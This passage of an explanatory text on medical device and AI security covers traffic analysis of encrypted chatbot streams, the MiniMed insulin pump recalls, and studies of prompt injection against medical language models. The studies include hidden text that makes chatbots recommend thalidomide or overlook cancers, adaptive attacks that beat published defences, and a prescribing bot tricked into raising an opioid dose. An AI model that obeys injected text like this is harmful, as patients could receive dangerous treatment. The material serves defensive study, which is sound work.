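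The attack's *precision* is the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic, and its *recall* is the share of conversations about the topic that it flagged. On a measure that combines the two, where 100 per cent is perfect, the best attack scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for one of Amazon's models.

Few people in real traffic ask about any one topic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could pick out 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms.

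This projection is less certain than it looks. Even if the attack had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an attack that found 20 of 100 conversations about money laundering among a million others would also flag some 256 innocent ones, and its precision would be 7 per cent instead of 100. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. They also give reasons why a real adversary might do better than they did, since the attack improved with more training data and an eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations.

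They list health among the subjects at risk but did not test it. Nothing about the attack is specific to money laundering, so it would probably work for some medical questions. It may work less well for a broad subject such as cancer, because the 100 test questions were all close variants and presumably drew similar answers.

The encryption kept the content unreadable throughout, and McDonald and Bar Or stress that they found no weakness in it. The false assumption was that an unreadable conversation is also private. Noninterference would require the traffic of two conversations on different topics to be indistinguishable.

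The surest protection is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, but this uses extra bandwidth and delays the answers. The researchers tried three cheaper methods. The table shows how well the attack scored against GPT-4o mini, which they picked because it was especially hard to protect:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
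| Mixing in fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or found that sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. The fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. The researchers thought that random text probably reduced the danger enough that it no longer mattered in practice, at least against the attacks known at the time.

The researchers began warning the providers in June 2025 and published in November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences, so the scores for those four companies predate the fixes. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never replied.

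## Insulin pumps that obey any valid command

An eavesdropper can learn about a patient's illness, but someone who can send messages to a medical device may be able to change the patient's treatment. Between 2018 and 2022, Medtronic, a large maker of medical devices, issued three warnings that a person near the user of certain MiniMed insulin pumps might be able to make them deliver too much or too little insulin. This would not require a malfunction, because the pumps carried out valid commands without reliably checking who had sent them.

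### From a glucose reading to a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose (blood sugar). Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, and too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures, coma or death. An insulin pump is a small computer with a reservoir of insulin, which it delivers under the skin through a thin tube.

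Insulin dosing is a loop. A sensor or a finger-prick meter measures glucose, software or the patient works out a dose, the pump delivers it, and the next measurement shows the effect. Some systems run the whole loop automatically, while others need a person to take part. *SAM*, by Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues, describes a system of the second kind, in which an app called d-Nav recommends a dose and the patient or a carer sets the pump. A remote control bypasses the calculation and sends a dose command straight to the pump.

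To bring high glucose down, a simple calculator uses this rule:

correction dose = (measured glucose − target) / correction factor

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Suppose Clara's target is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and her factor is 50. At 310 mg/dL she needs (310 − 110) / 50 = 4 units.

Now suppose Clara's glucose is already 110, but the calculator receives a reading of 310. It again computes 4 units, which is the right answer for that input, and the pump delivers exactly 4 units, enough to lower her glucose by 200 mg/dL. When little more than a quarter of the dose has acted, her glucose is down to 54, which doctors consider seriously low. Unless she eats or somebody helps her, she may lose consciousness. The opposite error is also dangerous. If her glucose is 310 and the reading is 110, the calculator recommends no insulin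 and her glucose stays high.

The specification, S, is to calculate the dose from the reading received and to deliver the dose in any valid command. The requirement, R, is that Clara gets the insulin her body needs. The domain assumptions, D, are that the reading describes Clara's blood now and that the command comes from Clara or someone caring for her.

The first assumption is only roughly true, even when the sensor works as designed. Wearable sensors measure glucose in the fluid around the cells, and WTOP News' *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026) reports that their readings can lag up to 15 minutes behind a blood test. If Clara's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, her sensor may show a value 30 mg/dL too high, and the rule then gives 0.6 units too much insulin.

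### Checking where a command came from

A pump can check a radio message in several ways, each of which leaves something open:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The message is a valid command | Who sent it |
| Authentication | It came from a device that holds the right secret key | Whether that device may give this command |
| Authorisation | The device may give this command | Whether the command is new |
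| Freshness | The command is not a copy of an earlier one | Whether the dose is right for the patient |

A message authentication code lets the pump detect an altered command but not a replayed one, because an exact copy of a message includes a correct code. To prevent replays, designers can number the messages and have the pump refuse any number it has already received.

The three MiniMed warnings concern different gaps in these checks:

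| | Remote controllers | 508 and Paradigm pumps | 600 series pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | August 2018 | June 2019 | September 2022 |
| Exposed function | Remote bolus (a single dose given at once) | Pump settings and insulin delivery | Insulin delivery, including remote bolus |
| Weakness | No protection against copied commands | No proper authentication or authorisation | Possible unauthorised access while the user links the pump to another device |
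| Number affected | 31,310 controllers in the US | About 4,000 US patients | 399,651 pumps in the US and abroad |
| Confirmed injuries | None | None | None |
| Main advice | At first, switch the feature off when not in use; from 2021, return the controller | Change to a newer pump | Switch remote bolus off; link devices in private |

In May 2018, an outside researcher reported the problem with the remote controllers. Medtronic had distributed them since August 1999, according to the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps*. The company first warned only users whose pumps were under warranty, but in 2021 it wrote to everyone it believed might still have a controller. That letter, *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE RECALL*, states that the risks of continued use outweigh the benefits, although the company had learned of no new problem since 2018 and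 had received no reports of injury.

The 2019 recall went further because the weakness was in the radio protocol the pumps also used to communicate with glucose meters and sensors. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps* that the protocol "does not properly implement authentication or authorization". Medtronic could not update the pumps to fix this. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) advised patients to ask for a prescription for a better-protected model and, until they had one, to keep the pump's serial number private, watch their glucose closely and cancel any dose they had not requested. The estimate of 4,000 patients comes from the American Hospital Association (2019).

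One of the newer models also had a weakness. Mulero (2019), in *FDA Warns of Cyber Risk With Medtronic Insulin Pumps*, named the MiniMed 670G as the alternative for American patients, and three years later it was one of two models in the 600 series notice. The new weakness was narrower, because an attacker had to be nearby while the user was linking devices. But remote bolus, which had been off by default on the older pumps, was now on by default, so MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2022) asked even people who had never used the feature to switch it off. It also warned them not to give insulin based on a glucose reading they had not started themselves, because a false reading, like a false command, can cause a wrong dose.

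The FDA put the remote controllers in Class I, its most serious category of recall, and the 600 series in Class II. (Recall classes run in the opposite direction from device classes, where class III carries the most risk.)

Whether all these pumps worked as intended depends on what their specifications required. A pump that only had to carry out valid commands met its specification. If the specification also required authentication and the pump lacked it, the pump malfunctioned. CISA's word "properly" is compatible with either case. The remote controllers are the clearest example of correct operation, because a copied command would produce exactly the dose it encoded. The 600 series is a less clear example, because the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed 600 Series Insulin Pump Systems* (2022) gives the cause as "component change control", which suggests a lapse in how the company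 managed changes to its parts.

### What patients lost with the open link

The remote controller let people take insulin without pressing buttons on the pump, which is convenient for someone who wears the pump under clothing or for a parent giving a child a dose. Anyone who followed the 2021 letter gave up this convenience to avoid a danger that, as far as Medtronic knew, had hurt nobody. The FDA itself pointed out in a 2019 statement that wireless technology can make care safer and more convenient, as reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA warns about potential cybersecurity concerns with certain Medtronic insulin pumps* (2019).

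Patients who had built their own automated systems had more to lose. A home-built controller reads the glucose sensor, calculates a dose and sends the pump a command by radio. It can reduce insulin during the night if glucose is falling, without waking anyone. This works only if the pump accepts commands from a device its manufacturer never approved. A pump without authentication does, but the same gap might let a stranger interfere with the patient's treatment.

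The official advice was not to connect anything to the pump unless Medtronic had authorised it. A patient who followed this advice would have had to stop using a home-built system and go back to making decisions that software had been making every few minutes. For some people this could well be a bigger risk than an attack. But home-built systems have dangers too. The diabetes specialist Joel Zonszein told HealthDay (2019) that the FDA does not regulate them, and that they could also be open to hacking because people share the instructions online.

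A manufacturer could add authentication without excluding such patients by letting a pump's owner register a controller of their choice. The pump would then accept that controller's commands and reject a stranger's. The manufacturer would still have to consider what happens when the owner's software calculates a bad dose, and it may not want responsibility for that.

### Random errors and chosen ones

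Suppose one sensor reading in 100,000 is, by chance, too high by at least 200 mg/dL. Clara's sensor takes a reading every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, so she would get about one such reading a year. Her pump's designers could require two high readings in a row before the pump gives a correction. If the errors are independent, the chance that both readings in a given consecutive pair are wrong is 1 in 10 billion, and Clara would get a false pair about once in 95,000 years.

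This rule protects well against random errors but does nothing to stop an attacker who can send readings to the pump, because the attacker can send two as easily as one.

The difference can be put as a formula. Let x be an input, p(x) its probability in ordinary use and h(x) the harm it causes. Testing on ordinary inputs estimates the average harm:

average harm = Σ p(x) h(x)

An adversary who can send any input in a set A, and wants to do as much damage as possible, causes

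chosen harm = max h(x), for x in A

The second formula does not include probabilities. If the manufacturer eliminates nine of ten equally likely and equally harmful inputs, the average harm falls by 90 per cent, but the chosen harm stays the same if the tenth is still in A. A tiny error rate in a test of a million readings is therefore good evidence about Clara's ordinary days but almost none about what an adversary could do to her.

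Authentication makes A smaller, and ideally empty, but it doesn't make the dose calculation more accurate. Designers can also reduce h(x) by limiting how much insulin the pump gives over several hours, which helps against both accidents and attacks. With a limit of 1 unit, the false reading of 310 would cause Clara's glucose to fall from 110 to 60, which is low but much less dangerous. But if she really were at 310, the pump could only bring her down to 260.

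Safety engineers often rely on independence, as the two-reading rule does. Filippini and Simensen (2025) explain in *Safety and security co-design with application to medical device industry* that safety analysis of medical devices leaves out independent double faults because two unrelated failures at once are so unlikely. A device must remain acceptably safe after any single fault. This principle offers much less protection against an attacker, who can exploit several weaknesses together.

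Filippini and Simensen give an example, based on a real system, of software for radiotherapy of eye tumours. A radiotherapist watches live video of the patient's eye from another room and stops the beam if the eye moves. Old images would be dangerous, so the software checks the time stamped on each one. The developers analysed safety first and security later, and the assessment concluded that the software was safe and secure for its intended use. Filippini and Simensen then noticed that the checks relied on the system's clock, and that nothing would detect tampering with the clock. They do not report any attack on the system.

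The danger still depends on how likely an attack is. In 2019 Medtronic called the likelihood small and said an attacker would have to be fairly close, according to a KFF Health News round-up of coverage. In the same round-up, Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA said the risk of harm would be "significant" if the weakness were left unaddressed. Both statements can be true, because few patients have an enemy with the skill and equipment to attack a pump, but a patient who does faces a higher risk than average.

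The lack of confirmed injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an accidental fault. If thousands of remote controllers had been giving random extra doses since 1999, somebody would very probably have noticed. Attacks, however, could begin as soon as someone has a motive or an easier tool becomes available, even if the pumps haven't changed. An attack could also go unrecognized, because a patient whose glucose suddenly drops may assume that they miscalculated a dose.

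For the remote controllers, Medtronic listed six conditions that all had to hold for an attack to succeed. Four concerned the pump and its user, who had to have registered a controller, switched on two optional features and then ignored the pump's alert. CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed MMT-500/MMT-503 Remote Controllers (Update A)*, an update to the agency's August 2018 advisory, adds that the user could stop the dose after the alert. These four conditions reduce the danger. The other two required an attacker to be nearby, and it would be a mistake to multiply the risk by a small probability for each, because an attacker would be there on purpose.

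### False readings that did hurt people

Accidents in dosing systems have hurt many people. In November 2025 Abbott recalled about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because some gave falsely low readings. KSAT's *Recall issued for certain glucose sensors due to potentially inaccurate readings* (2026) reports seven deaths and 860 serious injuries associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. A patient who sees a false low may eat sugar or skip a dose when they need more insulin. Some people use these sensors with a connected insulin pump, and the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* includes instructions for them.

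Authentication would not have prevented this, because the readings came from the patient's own sensor. The two-reading rule would not help much either when a faulty sensor repeats its error for hours, because those errors are not independent.

Unlike the faulty sensors, the TRUE METRIX glucose meters, made by Trividia Health, did harm through their design. They showed the same code, E-5, for a test strip problem and for glucose above 600 mg/dL, which is an emergency. A user who misread the code might delay treatment or inject insulin they did not need. North Channel Star's *FDA warns risks of using TRUE METRIX blood glucose monitoring system* (2026) reports 114 serious injuries and one death associated with the issue by mid-January 2026.

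A pump can also be dangerous when it stops. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps, which sometimes detected a blockage that wasn't there, suspended insulin and waited for the user to respond. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. Stopping is the right response to a real blockage, but a patient who sleeps through the alarm gets no insulin. VIDAL's *Pods OMNIPOD (pompe à insuline externe)* covers a recall of Omnipod pumps the same year for a simpler fault, a torn tube that leaked insulin.

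In October 2026, Nova Biomedical issued a correction for a hospital glucose meter because a software flaw could link results to the wrong patient, Newsroom America reported. Even if the reading was accurate and the dose was calculated correctly from it, the patient could get the wrong amount of insulin.

### What US law now requires

Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity requirements for new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must plan how to find and deal with vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide updates. It must also supply a *software bill of materials*, a list of the device's software components, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Life-or-Death Stakes of Medical Device Cybersecurity* notes.

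The FDA's guidance on these requirements, revised in June 2025, treats devices with Bluetooth or other radio links as devices that "can connect to the internet". It recommends authentication, authorisation and encryption, among other controls, and advises manufacturers to assess security risks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents are a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it has to convince the FDA that its device is secure in some other way.

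The duty to provide updates addresses the most expensive part of the 2019 recall, when patients had to replace their pumps because Medtronic could not fix them. A list of components would have helped less, because the weakness was in how the pump communicated, not in another supplier's part. Manufacturers find it even harder to take responsibility for the sensors, meters and phones that patients connect to their products. Hallajiyan and colleagues point out that patients and clinicians assemble these systems themselves, often from several brands, so secure dosing software can still receive false readings from an insecure meter. They propose searching for such combinations automatically at the design stage.

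The law does not apply to devices that the FDA authorised before it took effect, unless the manufacturer changes them in a way that requires a new review. A patient who kept a Paradigm pump after 2019, perhaps because a home-built controller depended on it, still has a pump that nobody can update.

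## Medical chatbots that follow instructions from the wrong source

Unlike an insulin pump, which accepts only commands in its own radio format, a language model accepts ordinary sentences, so anyone who can give it text may be able to change what it does. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text where a model will process it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. In tests, researchers have used this to make medical models overlook visible cancers and recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to pregnant women.

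### One stream of text

When a hospital uses a language model to summarise records, its software combines the hospital's instructions, the doctor's request and the patient's record into one text, the prompt. The model then predicts its answer one token at a time from everything in the prompt. Because developers train models to follow instructions, the model is likely to follow a request in the prompt, and nothing in this process checks who wrote the request.

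In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a search box, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark which part of a prompt is the record, but the marks only influence the model's prediction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

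In *direct* injection, the attacker talks to the model, for instance to get a hospital's chatbot to list other patients' diagnoses. In *indirect* injection, the attacker instead puts instructions in text that the model will later process, such as a web page or a referral letter. A doctor who asks the model to summarize the letter may not know that anything is wrong.

### A note about a form

Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarise Daniel's record for the ward doctor and list his allergies. The record mentions a chest infection and an allergy to penicillin. It also contains a clerk's note asking a colleague to leave the allergy section blank until the pharmacist has confirmed it. A good summary lists the penicillin allergy as not yet confirmed by the pharmacist. A model that treats the note as an instruction to itself leaves the allergy out, and a doctor who reads only the summary may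 prescribe penicillin.

The clerk was writing about a form and meant no harm. But someone who wanted to hurt Daniel could add a similar sentence to a letter that the hospital imports into his record.

The specification, S, is to carry out the instructions in the prompt. The requirement, R, is that the doctor learns what matters about Daniel. The domain assumption, D, is that only the hospital and the doctor have put instructions in the prompt, and the clerk's note makes D false.

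Telling the model to ignore every order it finds in a record would not work either. A doctor who asks it to draft a to-do list from a specialist's letter wants it to use sentences such as "Repeat the blood test in two weeks." An authentication code, which lets a pump check where a command came from, could show that the letter came from the specialist, but not what the model should do with each sentence.

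### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its customers used a compiler that could write debugging information to any file they named. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in the folder where the compiler kept statistics, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place to write debugging information. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing information.

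The file-writing code was correct when the programmers wrote it, and it became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to keep the two apart. Hardy blames neither the code nor a missing check.

His remedy was a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file. The customer has none for the billing file, so the compiler can't mistakenly use its own permission on that file.

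A language model with access to a hospital's systems is in a similar position. The hospital gives it authority to read records or book tests, but text written by a stranger can influence how it uses that authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", because programmers can repair a compiler like Tymshare's but can't separate instructions from data inside a model.

### Accuracy on clean records

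Testing a chatbot on ordinary records won't reveal whether it obeys instructions embedded in a record, just as testing an insulin pump on ordinary glucose readings reveals little about what an attacker could do to it. If no test record contains an embedded instruction, a model that always ignores such instructions and one that always obeys them can both score 99 per cent. Even if one record in 10,000 contains such an instruction, their scores differ by only about 0.01 percentage points.

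Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested models both with and without interference. They gave four models 100 video clips with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a gauze sponge left in the body. Then they repeated the test with misleading text, either in the prompt or on screen throughout the clip:

| Model | Clean clips | Misleading text in the prompt | Misleading text on screen |
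|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

The two Gemini models were 6 percentage points apart on clean clips but 28 points apart with misleading text on screen. Qwen did better than GPT-o4-mini-high on clean clips but worse with the misleading text.

Medical exam questions can miss another kind of tampering. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o on deliberately harmful answers. On three standard sets of medical questions, these versions scored about as well as versions trained on clean answers.

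### From red ginseng to thalidomide

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested whether hidden text could make chatbots give patients dangerous advice. The study used three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and 12 scripted conversations of six turns each. In each conversation, the patient described a complaint, asked for treatment, received a recommendation and then asked whether it was safe.

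The team ran every scenario three times per model with hidden text in the patient's request for treatment and three times without it, for a total of 216 dialogues. Some of the hidden text was meant to steer the model towards a product with a pitch tailored to the patient's details, and the rest cited invented studies or guidelines. The team counted an attack as successful if the model then gave the unsafe recommendation.

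It did so in 102 of the 108 dialogues with hidden text (94.4 per cent) and in 4 of the 108 without. Success hardly depended on how dangerous the recommendation was:

| Level of harm | Example | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes | 27 of 27 |
| High | Oxycodone, an opioid, for a severe cough | 33 of 36 |
| Extremely high | Thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy | 42 of 45 |

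The published text gives the last two results the other way round, but the researchers seem to have swapped them, since the study had nine attacks on each of four high-harm scenarios and five extremely harmful ones.

All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The other two models gave the unsafe recommendation every time.

The models often didn't correct the mistake when the patient asked about safety. The unsafe advice was still there in the last turn of 75 of the 108 dialogues (69 per cent). It persisted in 31 of 36 for Gemini, 30 of 36 for GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 36 for Claude. The attack didn't cause all of this. In the opioid scenarios, the models gave unsafe advice in the last turn of 18 of 36 dialogues with hidden text, but they also gave mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of 36 without it.

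In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, with hidden text in the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. None recommended it without the hidden text. The result shows that larger models could fail in this way, but five attempts are too few to estimate how often. A model that recommended the drug only 55 per cent of the time would still do so in all five attempts in about one experiment in 20.

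The conversations were simulated, so there was no patient or doctor who might have noticed the bad advice. An attacker would also need a way to alter the patient's message before it reached the model, such as a malicious browser extension. Newer models may respond differently.

### Hidden text in cancer images

An attacker can also hide instructions in a picture. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images, including scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides, from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They asked four models to describe the images with and without an added written instruction to report no disease. Some of these instructions were too small or faint for a person to notice easily.

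| Model | Lesions missed without added text | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, these models missed too many cancers to replace a radiologist. Faint text worked less well on the two Claude models. Every image showed cancer, so the study couldn't test whether hidden text causes false alarms. The surgical videos allowed a check for false alarms because some clips showed no bleeding. Qwen's accuracy on those clips fell from 70 to 3 per cent when text on screen falsely reported bleeding.

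### Following instructions or failing to rank them

Clusmann and colleagues expect prompt injection to be hard to fix because the model is "simply following the (altered) instructions". On this view, the model works as intended, and the only thing wrong is the assumption about who wrote the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that models that are better at following instructions are also more vulnerable to malicious ones. Yang and colleagues gave several models real patient notes along with a malicious prompt. Dangerous drug combinations rose from 1 to 61 per cent of GPT-4o's recommendations and from 3 to 86 per cent of Llama 3.3's. For PMC-Llama, an older model trained on medical texts, they rose only from 2.5 to 11 per cent. The researchers attribute this smaller rise to the model's poor ability to interpret instructions.

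The other view is that a model should rank instructions by their source, with the developer's first and the user's second, and treat documents only as information. Developers call this an *instruction hierarchy* and train models to follow it. On this view, a model that obeys an order in a referral letter is malfunctioning, because it departs from its specification. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Their tests at Google DeepMind used harmless goals, such as making a model that was booking a tutor also log somebody's vital signs. They consider this "bad instruction following" even if it hurts nobody.

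Training has helped, which suggests that models can learn to rank instructions. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks that people devised in a public competition now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

It would be misleading to say that a model with this training is working correctly when an indirect injection succeeds, but ranking sources does not prevent every attack. In the JAMA study, the hidden text was part of the patient's own message, so a model that ranked sources perfectly would still have given it the patient's authority. Some of the text was false evidence rather than an instruction, and false evidence can mislead even a model that ignores all instructions in documents. The ginseng scenarios are therefore fairly good examples of a system that works as intended on a corrupted input. The thalidomide scenario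 is a weaker example, because a medical chatbot should refuse to recommend that drug to a pregnant woman, whoever asks.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers can filter a model's inputs and outputs, limit what it may do, require a person to approve its actions, and train it to rank sources of instructions.

Defences often look better in tests than they are, because the tests use a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90 per cent succeeded against most of the defences. Two of the defences made the trusted part of the prompt more prominent. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per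 cent of the time.

Both models and attackers have improved since then. In the Google DeepMind tests, published in November 2026, AI agents worked together to find injections that would succeed against four versions of Gemini and several openly available models. The strongest attackers could trick even the most robust models, and every model became less resistant as the attackers became more capable. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, and a model might refuse a harmful action more often than a harmless one. Even so, a hospital could not assume that a model that resists known attacks will also resist a more capable attacker.

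Filters on incoming text have a similar weakness. David C warns against blocking known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation, but this did not significantly reduce the attacks' success rate. Adding an instruction to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the success rate fell from 65 to 28 per cent.

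Checks in ordinary program code can be much stronger. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine set-ups for protecting secrets given to a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that searched each answer for the secrets before the user saw it let none through in 15,000 attacks.

A program can detect a known password more easily than bad medical advice, but some medical rules are as definite as a password match. If the hospital's prescribing software checks each new drug against the allergy list in its database, it will block Daniel's penicillin even though the summary omitted his allergy.

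Limited permissions reduce the damage from a successful attack. David C recommends that a model have no more authority than the person whose text it is processing. A model that reads letters from strangers should therefore not be able to change prescriptions. Like Hardy's capabilities, this restriction works even if the model gets confused.

In a Utah pilot, software from the company Doctronic has been able to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval since December 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes these as routine renewals based on guidelines. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the security firm Mindgard fed Doctronic's public chatbot fake regulatory updates and got it to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin.

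Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that such text "doesn't authorize a prescription", as MedCity News (2026) reported. The pilot excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin, new prescriptions and changes to treatment. If these limits work as he described, a manipulated conversation could not produce the larger dose. Mindgard tested the public chatbot, not the Utah system, so its results don't show whether the pilot's limits work. Researchers warned that a user might still influence renewals of permitted drugs or the summary that a doctor reads.

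In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose human approval for actions that a model can't safely take alone. In their example, a discharge assistant drafts changes to a patient's medicines, and a clinician must approve the changes before the software updates the record. They would combine this with identity checks, filters and limited permissions so that no single failure is enough to cause harm, but they have not tested the combination.

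Approval works best when the mistake is visible. A clinician can recognise thalidomide on a pregnant woman's drug list, but nothing in Daniel's summary shows that an allergy is missing. The doctor would have to read the record to find out, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Doctors who get used to good summaries may also check them less carefully, as some do with marks on a colonoscopy screen.

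### No confirmed injuries

None of these studies or news reports describes a patient harmed by prompt injection. The researchers ran their attacks in simulations or on test accounts, and the attacks' success rates do not measure how often anyone attacks a real hospital. An attacker would need a motive and a way to get text into a patient's record or messages.

A real attack could easily look like an ordinary error, because language models also leave things out of summaries when nobody has interfered. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. With those logs, if Daniel's doctor noticed that the allergy was missing, the hospital could look up the prompt and find the sentence that caused the omission.

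## A hazard analysis of a diagnostic tool that has not failed

Engineers would rather find such dangers while a system is still being designed than have a hospital trace an error after a doctor notices it. One method for doing this is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who separates safety from reliability, developed with John Thomas for systems in which people, software and machines interact. Analysts start from the outcomes they want to prevent and work back to the decisions that could cause them, whether or not anything breaks.

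*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that helps doctors diagnose disease from images. The team's prototype classifies close-up photographs of moles as harmless or as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It gives a doctor its classification and an explanation, and the doctor makes the final decision. The team had not yet tried the prototype with clinicians, so there had been no accident to analyze.

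### Losses, hazards and controllers

STPA has four steps. In the first, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Hagiwara and colleagues list four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or wrong treatment, inaccurate diagnoses, and doctors losing trust in the software. They also list five hazards: the doctor relies too much on the software, the doctor rejects its advice without considering it, its explanations are unclear or inconsistent, communication between the doctor and the software breaks down, and the doctor misunderstands the output.

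They then turn each hazard into a constraint. For over-reliance, the constraint is that the doctor must not rely too heavily on the software. Programmers can't build that as it stands, so the remaining steps are meant to turn it into something they can.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains its parts. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that makes decisions. A *control action* is what the controller does to something else, and *feedback* is the information that comes back. The controller decides using a *process model*, its picture of the situation, which may be wrong. A thermostat switches the heating on and off according to the temperature it measures. If someone puts a lamp under it, the thermostat switches the heating off in a cold room, even though every part of the system is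 working.

In the diagnostic system, the doctor runs the software, asks it for clarification, checks its diagnosis and makes the final decision. The software is a second controller, which produces the diagnosis and the explanation. Hagiwara and colleagues examined what can go wrong between the doctor and the software. They excluded the imaging equipment, the treatment, and faults in the data or the algorithm, so their analysis does not cover why the software might misread a mole.

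### From over-reliance to a reminder on the screen

Suppose the software misses 5 in 100 melanomas, the rate its maker states. One busy afternoon it labels Frank's melanoma harmless, with high confidence. His dermatologist, Dr Evans, glances at the screen, agrees and sends him home. The software has not malfunctioned, because its error rate is no higher than stated.

In the third step, analysts look for *unsafe control actions*, which are control actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. They ask the same four questions about every control action in the diagram. For "the doctor checks the diagnosis", the answers might be:

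| Could it be unsafe if the doctor ... | Example |
|---|---|
| does not do it? | Dr Evans accepts "harmless" without examining the mole |
| does it? | She examines only the part of the mole that the software highlighted |
| does it too early, too late or in the wrong order? | She examines the photograph properly after Frank has gone home |
| stops too soon or goes on too long? | She starts comparing it with last year's photograph but breaks off when the next patient arrives |

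The context matters because skipping the check does no harm when the software is right. A complete entry would describe the doctor not checking the diagnosis when the software has missed a melanoma, and would name the resulting hazard. Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions. Two of them involve over-reliance, where the doctor either doesn't review the output adequately or accepts it without examining the reasoning behind it or considering alternatives.

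The fourth step is to find *loss scenarios*, the reasons a controller might act unsafely. Dr Evans's process model may be wrong, because the software has been right for weeks and she assumes it is right now. The feedback she gets may be poor, because the screen shows high confidence and no sign that this mole is unusual. Or the clinic may allow her only five minutes per patient. These causes need different remedies. For example, a longer appointment would do little for a doctor who never doubts the software.

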